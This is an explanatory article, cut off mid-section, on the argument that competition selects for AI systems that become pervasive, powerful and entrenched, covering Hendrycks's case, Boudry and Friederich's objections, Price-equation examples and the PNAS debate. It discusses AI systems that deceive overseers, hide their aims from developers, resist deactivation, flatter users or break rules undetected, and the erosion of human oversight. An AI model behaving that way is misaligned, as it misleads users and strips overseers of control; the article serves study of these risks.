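# Evolutionary pressures that make AI more pervasive, powerful and entrenched in society

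## The argument in outline

Companies, armies and governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to compete. The argument from evolutionary pressures holds that this competition acts on AI systems roughly as natural selection acts on organisms. Systems that help their owners win gain more users, other developers imitate them, and their makers build the next generation on them, while weaker designs disappear. Over many rounds, this process spreads AI through most of the economy and the state and makes it hard to remove, even if nobody intended this. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave the idea its present wording in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), where they warned that AI systems could become "increasingly pervasive, powerful, and entrenched in society".

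*Selection* here means a process in which some variants survive or multiply more than others because of their traits, so that those traits become more common. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three general conditions for it (variation, retention of traits between generations, and differences in fitness), and products in a market can meet them without having genes. *Fitness* means how much people or other AI systems copy, deploy or imitate a variant in the next round, whether or not the variant is good for anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of social media platforms, which keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hook users and discontinue those that don't, whatever the effect on users' wellbeing.

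### The chain of steps

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Rivals compete for customers, money, security or influence.
2. Those that use AI more gain an advantage in cost, speed or quality.
3. The others copy them, or lose ground and shrink.
4. As the systems prove themselves, organisations remove human checks to save time and money.
5. People and institutions come to depend on AI, because they no longer keep the staff, skills and procedures that used to do the work.
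6. Withdrawal becomes too costly for any one organisation to attempt, and in the end perhaps for a whole society.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same sequence in a short story, "Autonomous Economy". It begins with people letting AI draft their emails. The drafts are good and quick, so people hand over other jobs and supervise the AI less. Some companies automate whole departments, and their competitors do the same to keep up. AI systems increasingly deal with one another, and business moves too fast for people to follow, which gives them another reason to hand over even more. By the end, few people have any reason to learn how things work.

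*Delegation* is handing a task or decision to an AI system, with more or less human checking. The fourth step, where the checking falls away, is easy to overlook because nobody decides to abolish oversight. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines overseers who check everything carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, the checks seem to bring no benefit, and the company drops them. Its instructions also become less detailed. A company whose AI has produced targeted advertisements for a year from detailed human briefs may find it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign based on past successes. The AI needs more resources and authority for such open-ended work, so the company may give it access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems, and the power to hire and fire. Each of these decisions is reasonable on the evidence the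 company has, but a year without a correction is evidence only about the mistakes somebody would have noticed, under that year's conditions.

The chain can also break. If AI does a job badly, or costs more than the people it replaces, the second step fails and there is nothing to copy. A regulator can also require checks that a company would like to drop.

The argument differs from the more familiar fear of a sudden takeover because none of its six steps requires an AI system to plan anything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, contrasts them with conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. In the gradual scenarios, people hand over control themselves, usually for sensible local reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues expect complete reliance on AI to come from "a gradual slide into dependence" rather than a coup. The broadest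 form of that outcome is called *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Planning may still play a role late in the process, since Hendrycks expects some of the systems that spread to deceive their overseers or resist deactivation, but the earlier steps don't depend on it.

The word *selfish*, which is common in this literature, needs the same care because it has more than one meaning. Hendrycks calls a trait selfish if it tends to increase a system's own spread at others' expense. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without intending anything, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. By this standard, an AI system that automates a task and leaves a person jobless often counts as selfish already. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich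 use the word more narrowly in *The Selfish Machine?*, for a system that has its own continued existence among its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. This difference in meaning explains some of their disagreement with Hendrycks, but by no means all of it.

### Three separate claims

The argument combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. The first is that competition increases the use of AI. The second is that competition favours AI systems with characteristics that harm people. The third is that once the process has gone far enough, people cannot easily undo it.

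Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the claim about spread with a clothing company that keeps its manual looms while its competitors install industrial ones. The claim depends only on AI systems doing useful work more cheaply or faster, whatever they are like inside.

The claim about traits depends on much stronger assumptions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI system under the rule "never break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second system has every option the first has and more, so it will do better where cheating helps and is hard to detect. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development in a market can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that selfish traits follow. They argue that the selectors are people with foresight, who can choose docile systems as breeders choose docile dogs. They point out that flying has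 become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. This answers the fear of domination better than the fear of harm, since a system that flatters its users can also mislead them. Even if the argument is entirely right, it doesn't weaken the claim about spread, and might strengthen it, because obliging systems are easy to adopt.

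AI does not need harmful traits to be hard to reverse either. An honest and obedient system that runs a country's payments would be about as hard to switch off as a devious one, so long as nothing else could do the job. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraining its further development grow. Harmful traits without entrenchment would be a serious but familiar kind of problem, like a dangerous drug that a regulator can still withdraw. The catastrophic version of the argument, in which people lose control to systems that work against them, needs all three claims.

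The three adjectives in the Overview's phrase correspond only loosely to these claims. AI is *pervasive* when it does work in most sectors and in most organisations within them. *Powerful* can refer to what a system is able to do or to what people allow it to decide, and the second matters at least as much for this argument. A simple program with authority to refuse loans has a power over applicants that a far more capable chatbot without authority lacks. AI is *entrenched* in a role when removing it is far harder than not introducing it would have been. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper calls this outcome avoidable, since fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed procedures for switching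 over all make an interruption less disruptive.

Entrenchment differs from *lock-in*, the point at which past adoption of an option leads new users to choose it even if they would otherwise have preferred another. A company can be unable to stop using AI and still be free to change suppliers every year.

### Where the sorting happens

AI "evolves" through competition at several levels at once: among AI models and designs, among the organisations that use them, and among rules and working practices. Customer service shows all three. A shop might answer thousands of questions a week about late parcels, and AI often handles such routine service faster and more cheaply than a call centre, as PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) observes.

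Selection among AI models starts before the shop buys one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score on a training objective, as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Developers and users add another by discarding systems that perform poorly after release. The shop's manager might try three chatbots and keep the one that closes the most enquiries without involving a member of staff. If other buyers choose the same way, the developer will build a successor from that chatbot, and the two will form part of a *lineage*, a family of AI systems linked by descent through shared weights, data or training recipe. A chatbot can do well on the manager's measure by finding the customer's parcel, but also by wearing the customer out until they give up. Hendrycks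 notes more generally that appearing useful can help a product spread, just as being useful does.

At the level of organisations, the shop's costs fall and it cuts its prices. A competitor with a fully staffed call centre must then copy the arrangement, find customers who will pay extra to speak to a person, or shrink. Companies are what win or lose at this level. The shop may switch to another developer's chatbot and keep its whole advantage, so the use of AI can keep spreading even as particular models fall out of use.

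Managers can also carry practices, such as "chatbot first, a person only if the customer insists", from one company to the next, whichever software they buy. Lawmakers can change which practices are profitable. California's Assembly Bill 1609, signed in September 2026, covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026). From 1 January 2027, they must try to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or book a callback within one business day. Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* reports that shoppers in the European Union will also gain a right to ask for human help. A large company that planned to dismiss its last human agents now has a reason to keep some. A change in the rules therefore affects which companies do well, and through them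 which chatbots sell. But the California law makes only a limited change, because it protects access to a person and leaves the chatbot as the normal first contact.

### From Butler to the present

The argument appeared in print in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter by the novelist Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler proposes that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He argues that people improve the machines that serve them, devote their working lives to tending them, and so raise their own successors: "Day by day, however, the machines are gaining ground upon us." He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if readers object that this is impossible,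 then the harm is already done and human servitude has begun. The tone is half joking, but this is more or less the complete claim about reversal. Butler also guessed that machines would be kind to people as long as the machines depended on them. Boudry and Friederich complain, with some justification, that many early predictions of this sort treated evolution as a march towards perfection, which Darwin's theory does not support.

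More than a century later, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin based their argument mainly on economics. In *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin 1990, published the following year), they predicted that a new class of organisms, originally designed by humans, would probably appear within fifty to a hundred years, and they took computer viruses as early, imperfect examples. They thought economic incentives made this development unavoidable and expected it to enter daily life gradually. People would at first edit the designs for commercial purposes, but control over design could later pass to the products themselves. Change would be fast, because designers can pass on an improvement directly instead of waiting for chance mutations. Farmer and Belin also thought that self-reproducing war machines, once in place, might be impossible to dismantle even if everyone came to agree that they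 should go.

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied the reasoning to modern AI in 2023, opening with two invented stories. In the optimistic story, a single laboratory, OpenMind, discovers how to build human-level AI. It sells the algorithm at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own, and its researchers remain trustworthy. Their intentions then shape most or all of the world's human-level AI. In the other story, many companies adapt many systems to their own purposes, some with weaker constraints than others. Each company may be run by ordinary people with ordinary motives. The systems that win business spread, less successful companies copy them, and eventually the designers' hopes have little to do with what AI is like. Hendrycks considers the OpenMind story highly improbable. Several companies now sell rival models, which supports his view that there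 would be more than one developer but doesn't show what their competition selects for.

Hendrycks uses the second story to argue that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Section 3.3 of the Overview, published the same year, condensed this argument for a wide audience. It comes directly after accounts of the military and corporate AI races and treats both races as cases of one general process, so "pervasive, powerful, and entrenched" describes a trend across society rather than the result of any particular race.

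Boudry restated the philosophers' objection for general readers in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI lineages spread through deployment and vary through training, with no intention to reproduce. In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a *breeder scenario*, humans decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria. In an *ecosystem scenario*, AI systems multiply without human control, and which ones persist depends on their success in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich grant that the ecosystem scenario could be gravely dangerous, but they think AI development today is breeding. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that breeders who must beat their competitors have only nominal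 influence over what they breed.

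## The conditions for selection and how they apply to AI

Both sides in this dispute accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. When Lewontin first stated them in 1970, his wording required fitness itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) shows that this is stricter than necessary, because only the trait has to be inherited. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and children take after their parents in height, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects fitness by then. It therefore makes more sense to apply the conditions to one trait at a time than to ask whether AI as a whole evolves. For example, we can ask whether AI assistants differ in how hard they are to switch off, whether their successors keep that difference, and whether it affects how widely people deploy them.

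### Variation

Many different AI models already exist. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million of them from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to use. Many are *fine-tunes*, which are copies of an existing model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose. One language model from IBM had 146 derivatives over five generations. Hendrycks expects this variety to last, partly because a group of different models usually predicts more accurately than a single model.

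*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that modern AI systems lack heritable variation, since a typical model is a single block that cannot produce varied offspring. This fairly describes a single deployed model, but developers make the variants instead. Variation made on purpose still counts, since Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to require that variation be random. He adds, however, that selection may explain less of the outcome when the variation is already biased toward useful changes.

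A single dominant model would greatly reduce the variation that selection needs. If every organisation ran identical copies of one system, competition could still select among organisations and their working practices, but not among models. A large number of models can also hide a lack of variation. A million fine-tunes of a few base models may differ in language and subject matter but hardly at all in a trait such as honesty. If every assistant on the market is equally hard to remove, competition cannot make that trait more or less common.

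### Retention

Retention is most direct when developers reuse a model's *weights*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents repeated fine-tuning as a family tree. The root is a model that nobody has fine-tuned, and every other model starts training from its parent's weights. Developers also reuse code, data and training methods, so, as Hendrycks points out, even a model trained "from scratch" resembles earlier ones.

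Traits can also pass from one model to another through *distillation*, in which developers train a new model on text or other material that an older one has produced. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a simple version in which the developer draws samples from the parent model, perhaps adds some verified real data, and trains the child on the mixture. Without the real data, this process is the same as the standard model of chance inheritance in population genetics, and rare items are the most likely to be lost. If a piece of knowledge appears in 1% of the parent's outputs, a batch of a hundred samples has about a 37% chance of missing it. A lineage can therefore lose a trait by chance, without any competition.

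Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of different generations do. Laufer and colleagues found that models from the same family were more alike than random pairs. The licence changed in about 15% of the steps from parent to child, and the listed task in 23%. But these comparisons used the descriptions that accompany the models, not their weights or behaviour. They are decent evidence that families keep their uses and legal terms, and much weaker evidence that models inherit habits such as flattering the user.

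Siblings in these data were more alike than parents and children, the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. Developers seem to change their copies in the same few directions. The copies shift towards English, shorter documentation and more permissive licences, which sometimes appear to breach the original terms.

A trait would not be retained if developers kept replacing the designs that carried it with unrelated ones. Hendrycks thinks traits can be retained even when change is fast, because a population can change enormously in a year while each version still resembles the one just before it. But *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) notes that changes cannot accumulate when there is too much variation.

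### Why retention does not require reproduction

The mathematics of selection doesn't require biological reproduction, so it can be applied to chatbots and working practices. Some biologists would once have objected to extending Darwin's ideas this way. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists what one needs to measure selection: an earlier population, a later population, the value of the trait in each member, and a way to match later members to earlier ones. George Price, who devised the formula for measuring it, thought that selection could also apply to collections of inanimate objects.

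In *Populations without Reproduction*, the philosopher Charbonneau (2014) argues that to evolve by natural selection, a population needs some process that makes new members and some form of memory, but not lines of descent from parent to offspring. For example, a developer might train a model on the pooled outputs of ten older ones. The new model would pick up behaviors common among the ten, though no single one was its parent. Another philosopher, Bourrat, uses simple computer models in *From survivors to replicators* to argue that selection can occur without heredity or reproduction.

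In the simplest case, selection works through survival alone, without any copying. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and one so tightly integrated into daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. Suppose an organisation has fifty of each and, in a round of cuts, removes thirty of the easy ones and five of the integrated ones. The share of integrated systems rises from 50% to 69%.

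Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of case *culling* and is inclined to regard it as only part of evolution by natural selection. Papale (2021), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, explains that differences in survival can change the mix of a population, but that without new members the population only shrinks and has little chance to build up new adaptations. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the importance of lineage-forming reproduction in evolution by natural selection*, go further and deny that any of the cases Charbonneau and Papale cite shows full natural selection without lines of descent. The dispute matters less for AI than for some biological examples, since AI models do form lineages. But culling is enough for hard-to-remove systems to accumulate in an organisation, even if their designs never improve.

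### Differential fitness

People deploy and copy some models more than others. IBM's model had eighteen direct derivatives, and only two of those had any of their own. The most copied models are not always the most used. In the data that Laufer and colleagues collected, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded was a filter that detects explicit pictures. Many people use the filter, but comparatively few build on it. Any claim that a trait makes AI "fitter" should therefore specify whether the trait leads to more use or more successors.

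For selection to occur, the trait must also help cause the difference in success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* points out that unequal success could instead result from chance, which biologists call *drift*. Hendrycks's stricter version of the conditions requires that the trait be partly responsible. Suppose a chatbot spreads because it comes free with popular office software. Its chatty tone will spread too, but the tone isn't the cause, since a curt chatbot in the same package would have spread just as well.

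This condition would therefore be weak wherever habit, bundling or a single official supplier determined which AI people used. It would also be weak for any trait that buyers could not observe, either directly or through its effects.

### The Price equation

Price's formula, published in 1970, puts selection and retention into one sum. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that suits a population of AI systems:

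**change in the average of z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + E_sel(z′ − z)**

Here z is the value of a trait, f is a variant's fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. In the selection term, Cov is the *covariance*, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more successors. In the transmission term, z′ is the average value of the trait among a variant's successors, so z′ − z is how much the trait changes when it is passed on. E_sel is an average that gives more weight to variants with more successors.

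Suppose that 10% of deployed assistants are deeply integrated and hard to switch off (z = 1), while the rest are easy to switch off (z = 0). Companies carry the integrated assistants into the next generation at 1.5 times the rate of the others. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation would work with real ones.

1. Set the fitness of ordinary assistants at 1 and that of integrated ones at 1.5. Average fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05.
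2. The covariance is the average of (f / f̄) × z, minus the average of z. That is 0.1 × 1.5 / 1.05 − 0.1, or about 0.043.
3. If successors keep the trait unchanged, the transmission term is zero. The share of integrated assistants rises from 10% to 14.3%.

If the same advantage holds for six generations, the share reaches 56%. This can happen without anyone wanting it, and the share never rises by much more than ten percentage points in a single generation.

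Now suppose that developers remove the trait from 40% of the successors of integrated assistants, perhaps by giving them a standard way to export data and hand over to a competitor's product. Selection still raises the share by 4.3 percentage points, but the transmission term, −0.4 × 0.143, lowers it by 5.7 points. The share falls to 8.6%.

The outcome is sensitive to how many successors the developers redesign:

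| Successors stripped of the trait | Share after 1 generation | After 3 | After 6 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 27.3% | 55.9% | approaches 100% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 20.0% | approaches 40% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | stays at 10% |
| 40% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 4.3% | approaches zero |

Selection and deliberate redesign thus oppose each other, and we can compare the sizes of their effects. In the 20% row, developers make a real effort by fixing a fifth of the successors in every generation, yet the trait still quadruples before it levels off. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) discusses such balances in biology, where selection often improves a trait and errors in transmission degrade it. With AI, people can deliberately change the transmission term. This term also includes the common changes that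 Laufer and colleagues found between parent and child models, such as the drift towards English.

The equation holds for any population whose figures are known, but it doesn't provide those figures. A forecast for six generations also assumes that the rates stay constant, whereas companies might stop removing the trait once they noticed that it kept customers. Like any correlation, the covariance doesn't establish cause. It would be positive for the bundled chatbot's chatty tone even if the tone did nothing to help the chatbot spread.

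### Fisher's theorem

The biologist Ronald Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* (1930) is sometimes taken to mean that evolution always makes things better. Harris derives a version of it from the Price equation by letting the trait z be fitness itself. If successors are exactly like their predecessors, then:

**change in average fitness = Var(f) / f̄**

Var(f), the variance, measures how much fitness differs within the population. Since a variance is never negative, average fitness cannot fall. In the example without redesign, the variance is 0.0225, so average fitness rises by about 0.021, from 1.05 to 1.071.

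The guarantee holds only if traits pass to successors unchanged. When developers remove the trait from 40% of successors, average fitness falls to 1.043, which is good for people who want to be able to switch their assistants off.

Large design changes are a bigger problem for the theorem. Organisms mostly differ from their parents by small mutations, and even these can prevent the fittest type from taking over. Harris describes a case biologists call *survival of the flattest*, in which a type on a narrow fitness peak loses to a less fit type on a broad plateau. This happens because most mutations push the first type's offspring off the peak, while the second type's offspring remain viable. In the same way, an AI design that works very well only in one exact configuration could lose to a mediocre one that still works when modified.

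When a child system has a wholly new design, its parent's success may be almost no guide to how well it will do. Harris models AI systems that design their own successors and shows that average fitness can then fall generation after generation, even towards zero. He admits that this seems odd, since one would hardly expect a capable system to keep designing worse ones, and he needs further assumptions to guarantee improvement. The derivation also gives each design a fixed fitness, but in a market an unchanged assistant may lose business because its competitors have improved.

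### What counts as a generation

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines a generation of AI as one cycle of improving a model or agent. This definition works well for a developer who replaces one version with the next, but it is a simplification across the whole economy, where cycles overlap and differ in length. Someone may fine-tune a small model in an afternoon, while a ministry keeps its payment system for a decade. Godfrey-Smith similarly observes that individual people have parents and children, but a human population has no moment at which one generation ends and another begins.

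A shorter cycle can be an advantage in itself. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into two, one every day and the other every two days. If they start in equal numbers, the faster type makes up 97% of the population after ten days, even though both are equally fit by a simple count of offspring per individual. A developer that releases an improved model every three months has a similar advantage over one that takes six, if the improvements are about the same size.

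Speed is measured in generations because selection and transmission each act once per round. The rise from 10% to 56% takes six rounds, which means six years if companies replace their assistants annually and six months if they do so monthly. Hendrycks argues on these grounds that AI could evolve far faster than any organism, with many generations within minutes. That is conceivable for programs that edit and test themselves, but much less plausible when customers do the selecting, because they need time to discover which product serves them better.

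The number of generations also depends on how much of the change comes from selection. Lo and Zhao simulate a population after a change in its environment, when only one individual in 10,000 behaves in the best way. They count the generations until the population has made up 99% of the growth it was losing. With selection alone, this takes 145 generations on average, because the well-adapted type starts out so rare. If the others can learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on what they learn, it takes 22 generations. If they also try one random improvement per generation, it takes 6.2 generations.

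AI development resembles the faster cases more than the slowest one because developers keep what a model has learned. But those figures are based on the assumption that learning and experiment always move towards the right target. When Lo and Zhao set the wrong target, more experiments only lead the learners in the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

### What the conditions leave open

Hendrycks writes that once the conditions hold, the remaining question is how intense the evolutionary pressure will be, but it also matters which traits the pressure favors. He lists languages, musical genres, legal systems and car designs among the things that meet the conditions, and does not claim they are all dangerous. His case that AI is different rests on a separate argument about which traits competition rewards.

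The worked example shows this gap, because its calculation did not depend on z standing for being hard to switch off. If z had stood for admitting uncertainty, and companies had carried forward assistants with that trait at 1.5 times the usual rate, those assistants' share would have risen from 10% to 56% in the same six generations. If buyers had learned to avoid products they could not get rid of, so that companies carried integrated assistants forward at only two-thirds the rate of the rest, the integrated assistants' share would have fallen from 10% to 6.9% in the first generation, without any redesign.

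## Whether humans or open competition decide which AI systems spread

Which traits selection favours depends on who or what does the selecting. Wolves evolved without anyone choosing which of them would have cubs, while dog breeders produced the cocker spaniel by deciding which puppies would become parents. Both processes meet the Lewontin conditions. The main objection to the evolutionary argument is that AI development works like dog breeding, with people choosing which systems spread.

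Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions mid-argument. To establish that natural selection acts on AI, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which breeding also satisfies. But natural selection's record of producing selfish creatures comes from its blind form, in which nobody plans the outcome. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about the biology but think the difference is crucial for predicting what AI will be like.

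### Darwinian spaces

The difference is one of degree. Boudry and Friederich borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, in which each evolving population is a point. Each dimension is one way a population can resemble or differ from the textbook case of Darwinian evolution, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits. Some populations are only marginally Darwinian. Empires, for example, grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without variation.

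AI development differs from the evolution of wild animals on several of these dimensions:

| Dimension | Wild animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What determines which variants have successors | Survival and mating, with no plan | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |
| Where new variants come from | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes, with some trial and error |
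| Size of each change | Usually small | Anything from a small adjustment to a new design |
| How traits travel | From parents to offspring | From older models, and also between rival companies |

Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is who chooses the successors. If people choose, even random variation leads to what they want. Plant breeders sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations, and they still get better crops because they keep only the plants they like.

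AI development is less like evolution in the wild when engineers make large changes, because blind selection mostly works through small modifications. Engineers can discard a design and start again, so they can remove a bad trait in a single step if they know about it and want to.

The movement of traits between companies is harder to interpret. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements freely, because sharing mixes the lines of descent. But bacteria also swap genes between unrelated lineages, which is one way they become resistant to antibiotics. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that these bacteria don't have to wait for the right mutation, and that AI could do something similar. If a harmful trait sells well, companies that copy one another could spread it faster than inheritance alone would.

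### The case for tame AI

Biologists usually count a species as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this test, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI fully domesticated so far, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. For example, GPT-5 did not come about through OpenAI's GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild.

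Breeding can select against traits that help animals in the wild, such as aggression. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed from them, so aggressive dogs tend to leave fewer descendants. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to similarly weed out AI systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit. They don't conclude that domesticated AI is safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping control of every copy.

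A capable AI system might work out what its breeders are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection is nearly circular, because a system with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, deceit would have to increase in small steps over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that. Their reply is fair as an account of where selfishness comes from, but it offers less reassurance about keeping selfishness out, because training might produce a deceitful system in some other way. Boudry and Friederich set those cases aside.

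Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way developers build AI. An animal that cannot keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so all animal intelligence evolved to serve survival and reproduction. None of the selection steps in machine learning rewards a system for continuing to exist. Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, such as its weights, to reduce its errors on set tasks. Researchers choose *architectures*, the overall designs of models, that learn efficiently, and training procedures that reliably give useful results. Training also uses a model's errors to work out how to improve it, while a dead animal contributes nothing more to its species. Many AI products call up dozens of models for a brief task, so they aren't single entities that could survive anyway.

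Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, and that language models learn patterns of self-preservation from text written by people who want to stay alive. He thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than they could change a drive that the whole system was organised around.

Drexler's account fits training better than what happens after release. When a company renews or cancels a contract, it keeps or discards a whole product, so this selection can favour persistence even if no training step rewarded it. Drexler also argues that his opponents must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he need only show that some capable designs remain steerable. That is a good answer to the claim that dangerous AI is inevitable, but the evolutionary argument is about which of the possible designs people will copy. Drexler expects selection to favour systems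 that please people, and he fears that such systems could do catastrophic damage to people's judgement and abilities.

### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios correspond closely to domestic and feral animals, so they accept much of the philosophers' framework, but they disagree with the philosophers about how near the ecosystem scenario is.

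One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites. Tierra is safely enclosed, but Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are moving towards this kind of evolution. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding program from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that humans wrote the tests. A program gets descendants largely by fixing software bugs and solving coding problems that people set. He condensed the essay into *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to the journal, and Müller and colleagues replied in July.

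They disagree first about whether breeders can stay in control. Traditional breeders selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which made the animals no harder to manage, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This shows that skill can grow without any desire to dominate, but it is weak evidence about systems that write software and operate computers for hours on their own, because a chess program can only choose chess moves.

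Control over AI may also be spread among too many people to count as breeding. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. A developer may select for docility, and a platform may then select for engagement. Boudry compares these people to medieval farmers, who bred crops through countless separate decisions, without a central plan. He thinks a wide range of preferences makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. If a company selects AI to hook its users, he sees the product as something like a cigarette, harmful because of what people wanted from it. This answers the charge that selection is blind, but it also implies that breeding can do widespread harm.

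Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, put more emphasis on what breeders can see. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their outward behaviour (their *phenotype*), and testing may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 100,000, and its developer tests it in 10,000 conversations. There is about a 90% chance that the tests will miss the failure. If customers then have ten million conversations with the model a day, the failure will happen about a hundred times a day.

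Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genetics. But breeding also led to accidents, such as the potato varieties he and Friederich mention that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. Growers could discover such a fault one field at a time, whereas a developer can give the same model to millions of people on the day of its release. Testing isn't getting easier. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

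In their reply, Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They infer that regulators should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm of doing without a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, which kill far more people through air pollution. Several countries also suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID itself caused many more clots. Boudry is more sympathetic to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower "anti-catastrophe principle", which applies to severe and irreversible risks. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI, so the two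 sides disagree less about policy than their tone suggests.

Boudry thinks the main issue is what "goal" means. An animal's goals, he says, are stable drives that belong to a coherent self and include a deep impulse to stay alive, whereas a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context, and a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. He makes the same distinction for deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't intend to deceive, but the deception serves its genes, which become more common when it works. He argues that deception doesn't serve a language model in this way, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

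That last step is too strong. If a chatbot's misleading flattery wins customers, its developer has a reason to build the next model from it, and if the developer does, the flattery has helped the lineage spread. Boudry makes a better argument in his earlier essay, that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception reduces fitness. This holds for deception that developers detect and that harms their interests.

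### Breeders who compete with one another

Even if people choose every AI system deliberately, the overall result may be one nobody wanted. Suppose burglars always rob the house with the least frightening dog on the street. Each household then has a reason to buy a fiercer dog than its neighbours. Although breeders control every mating and each household makes a sensible choice, after a few years the burglars still rob one house and the dogs are a danger to children and postal workers.

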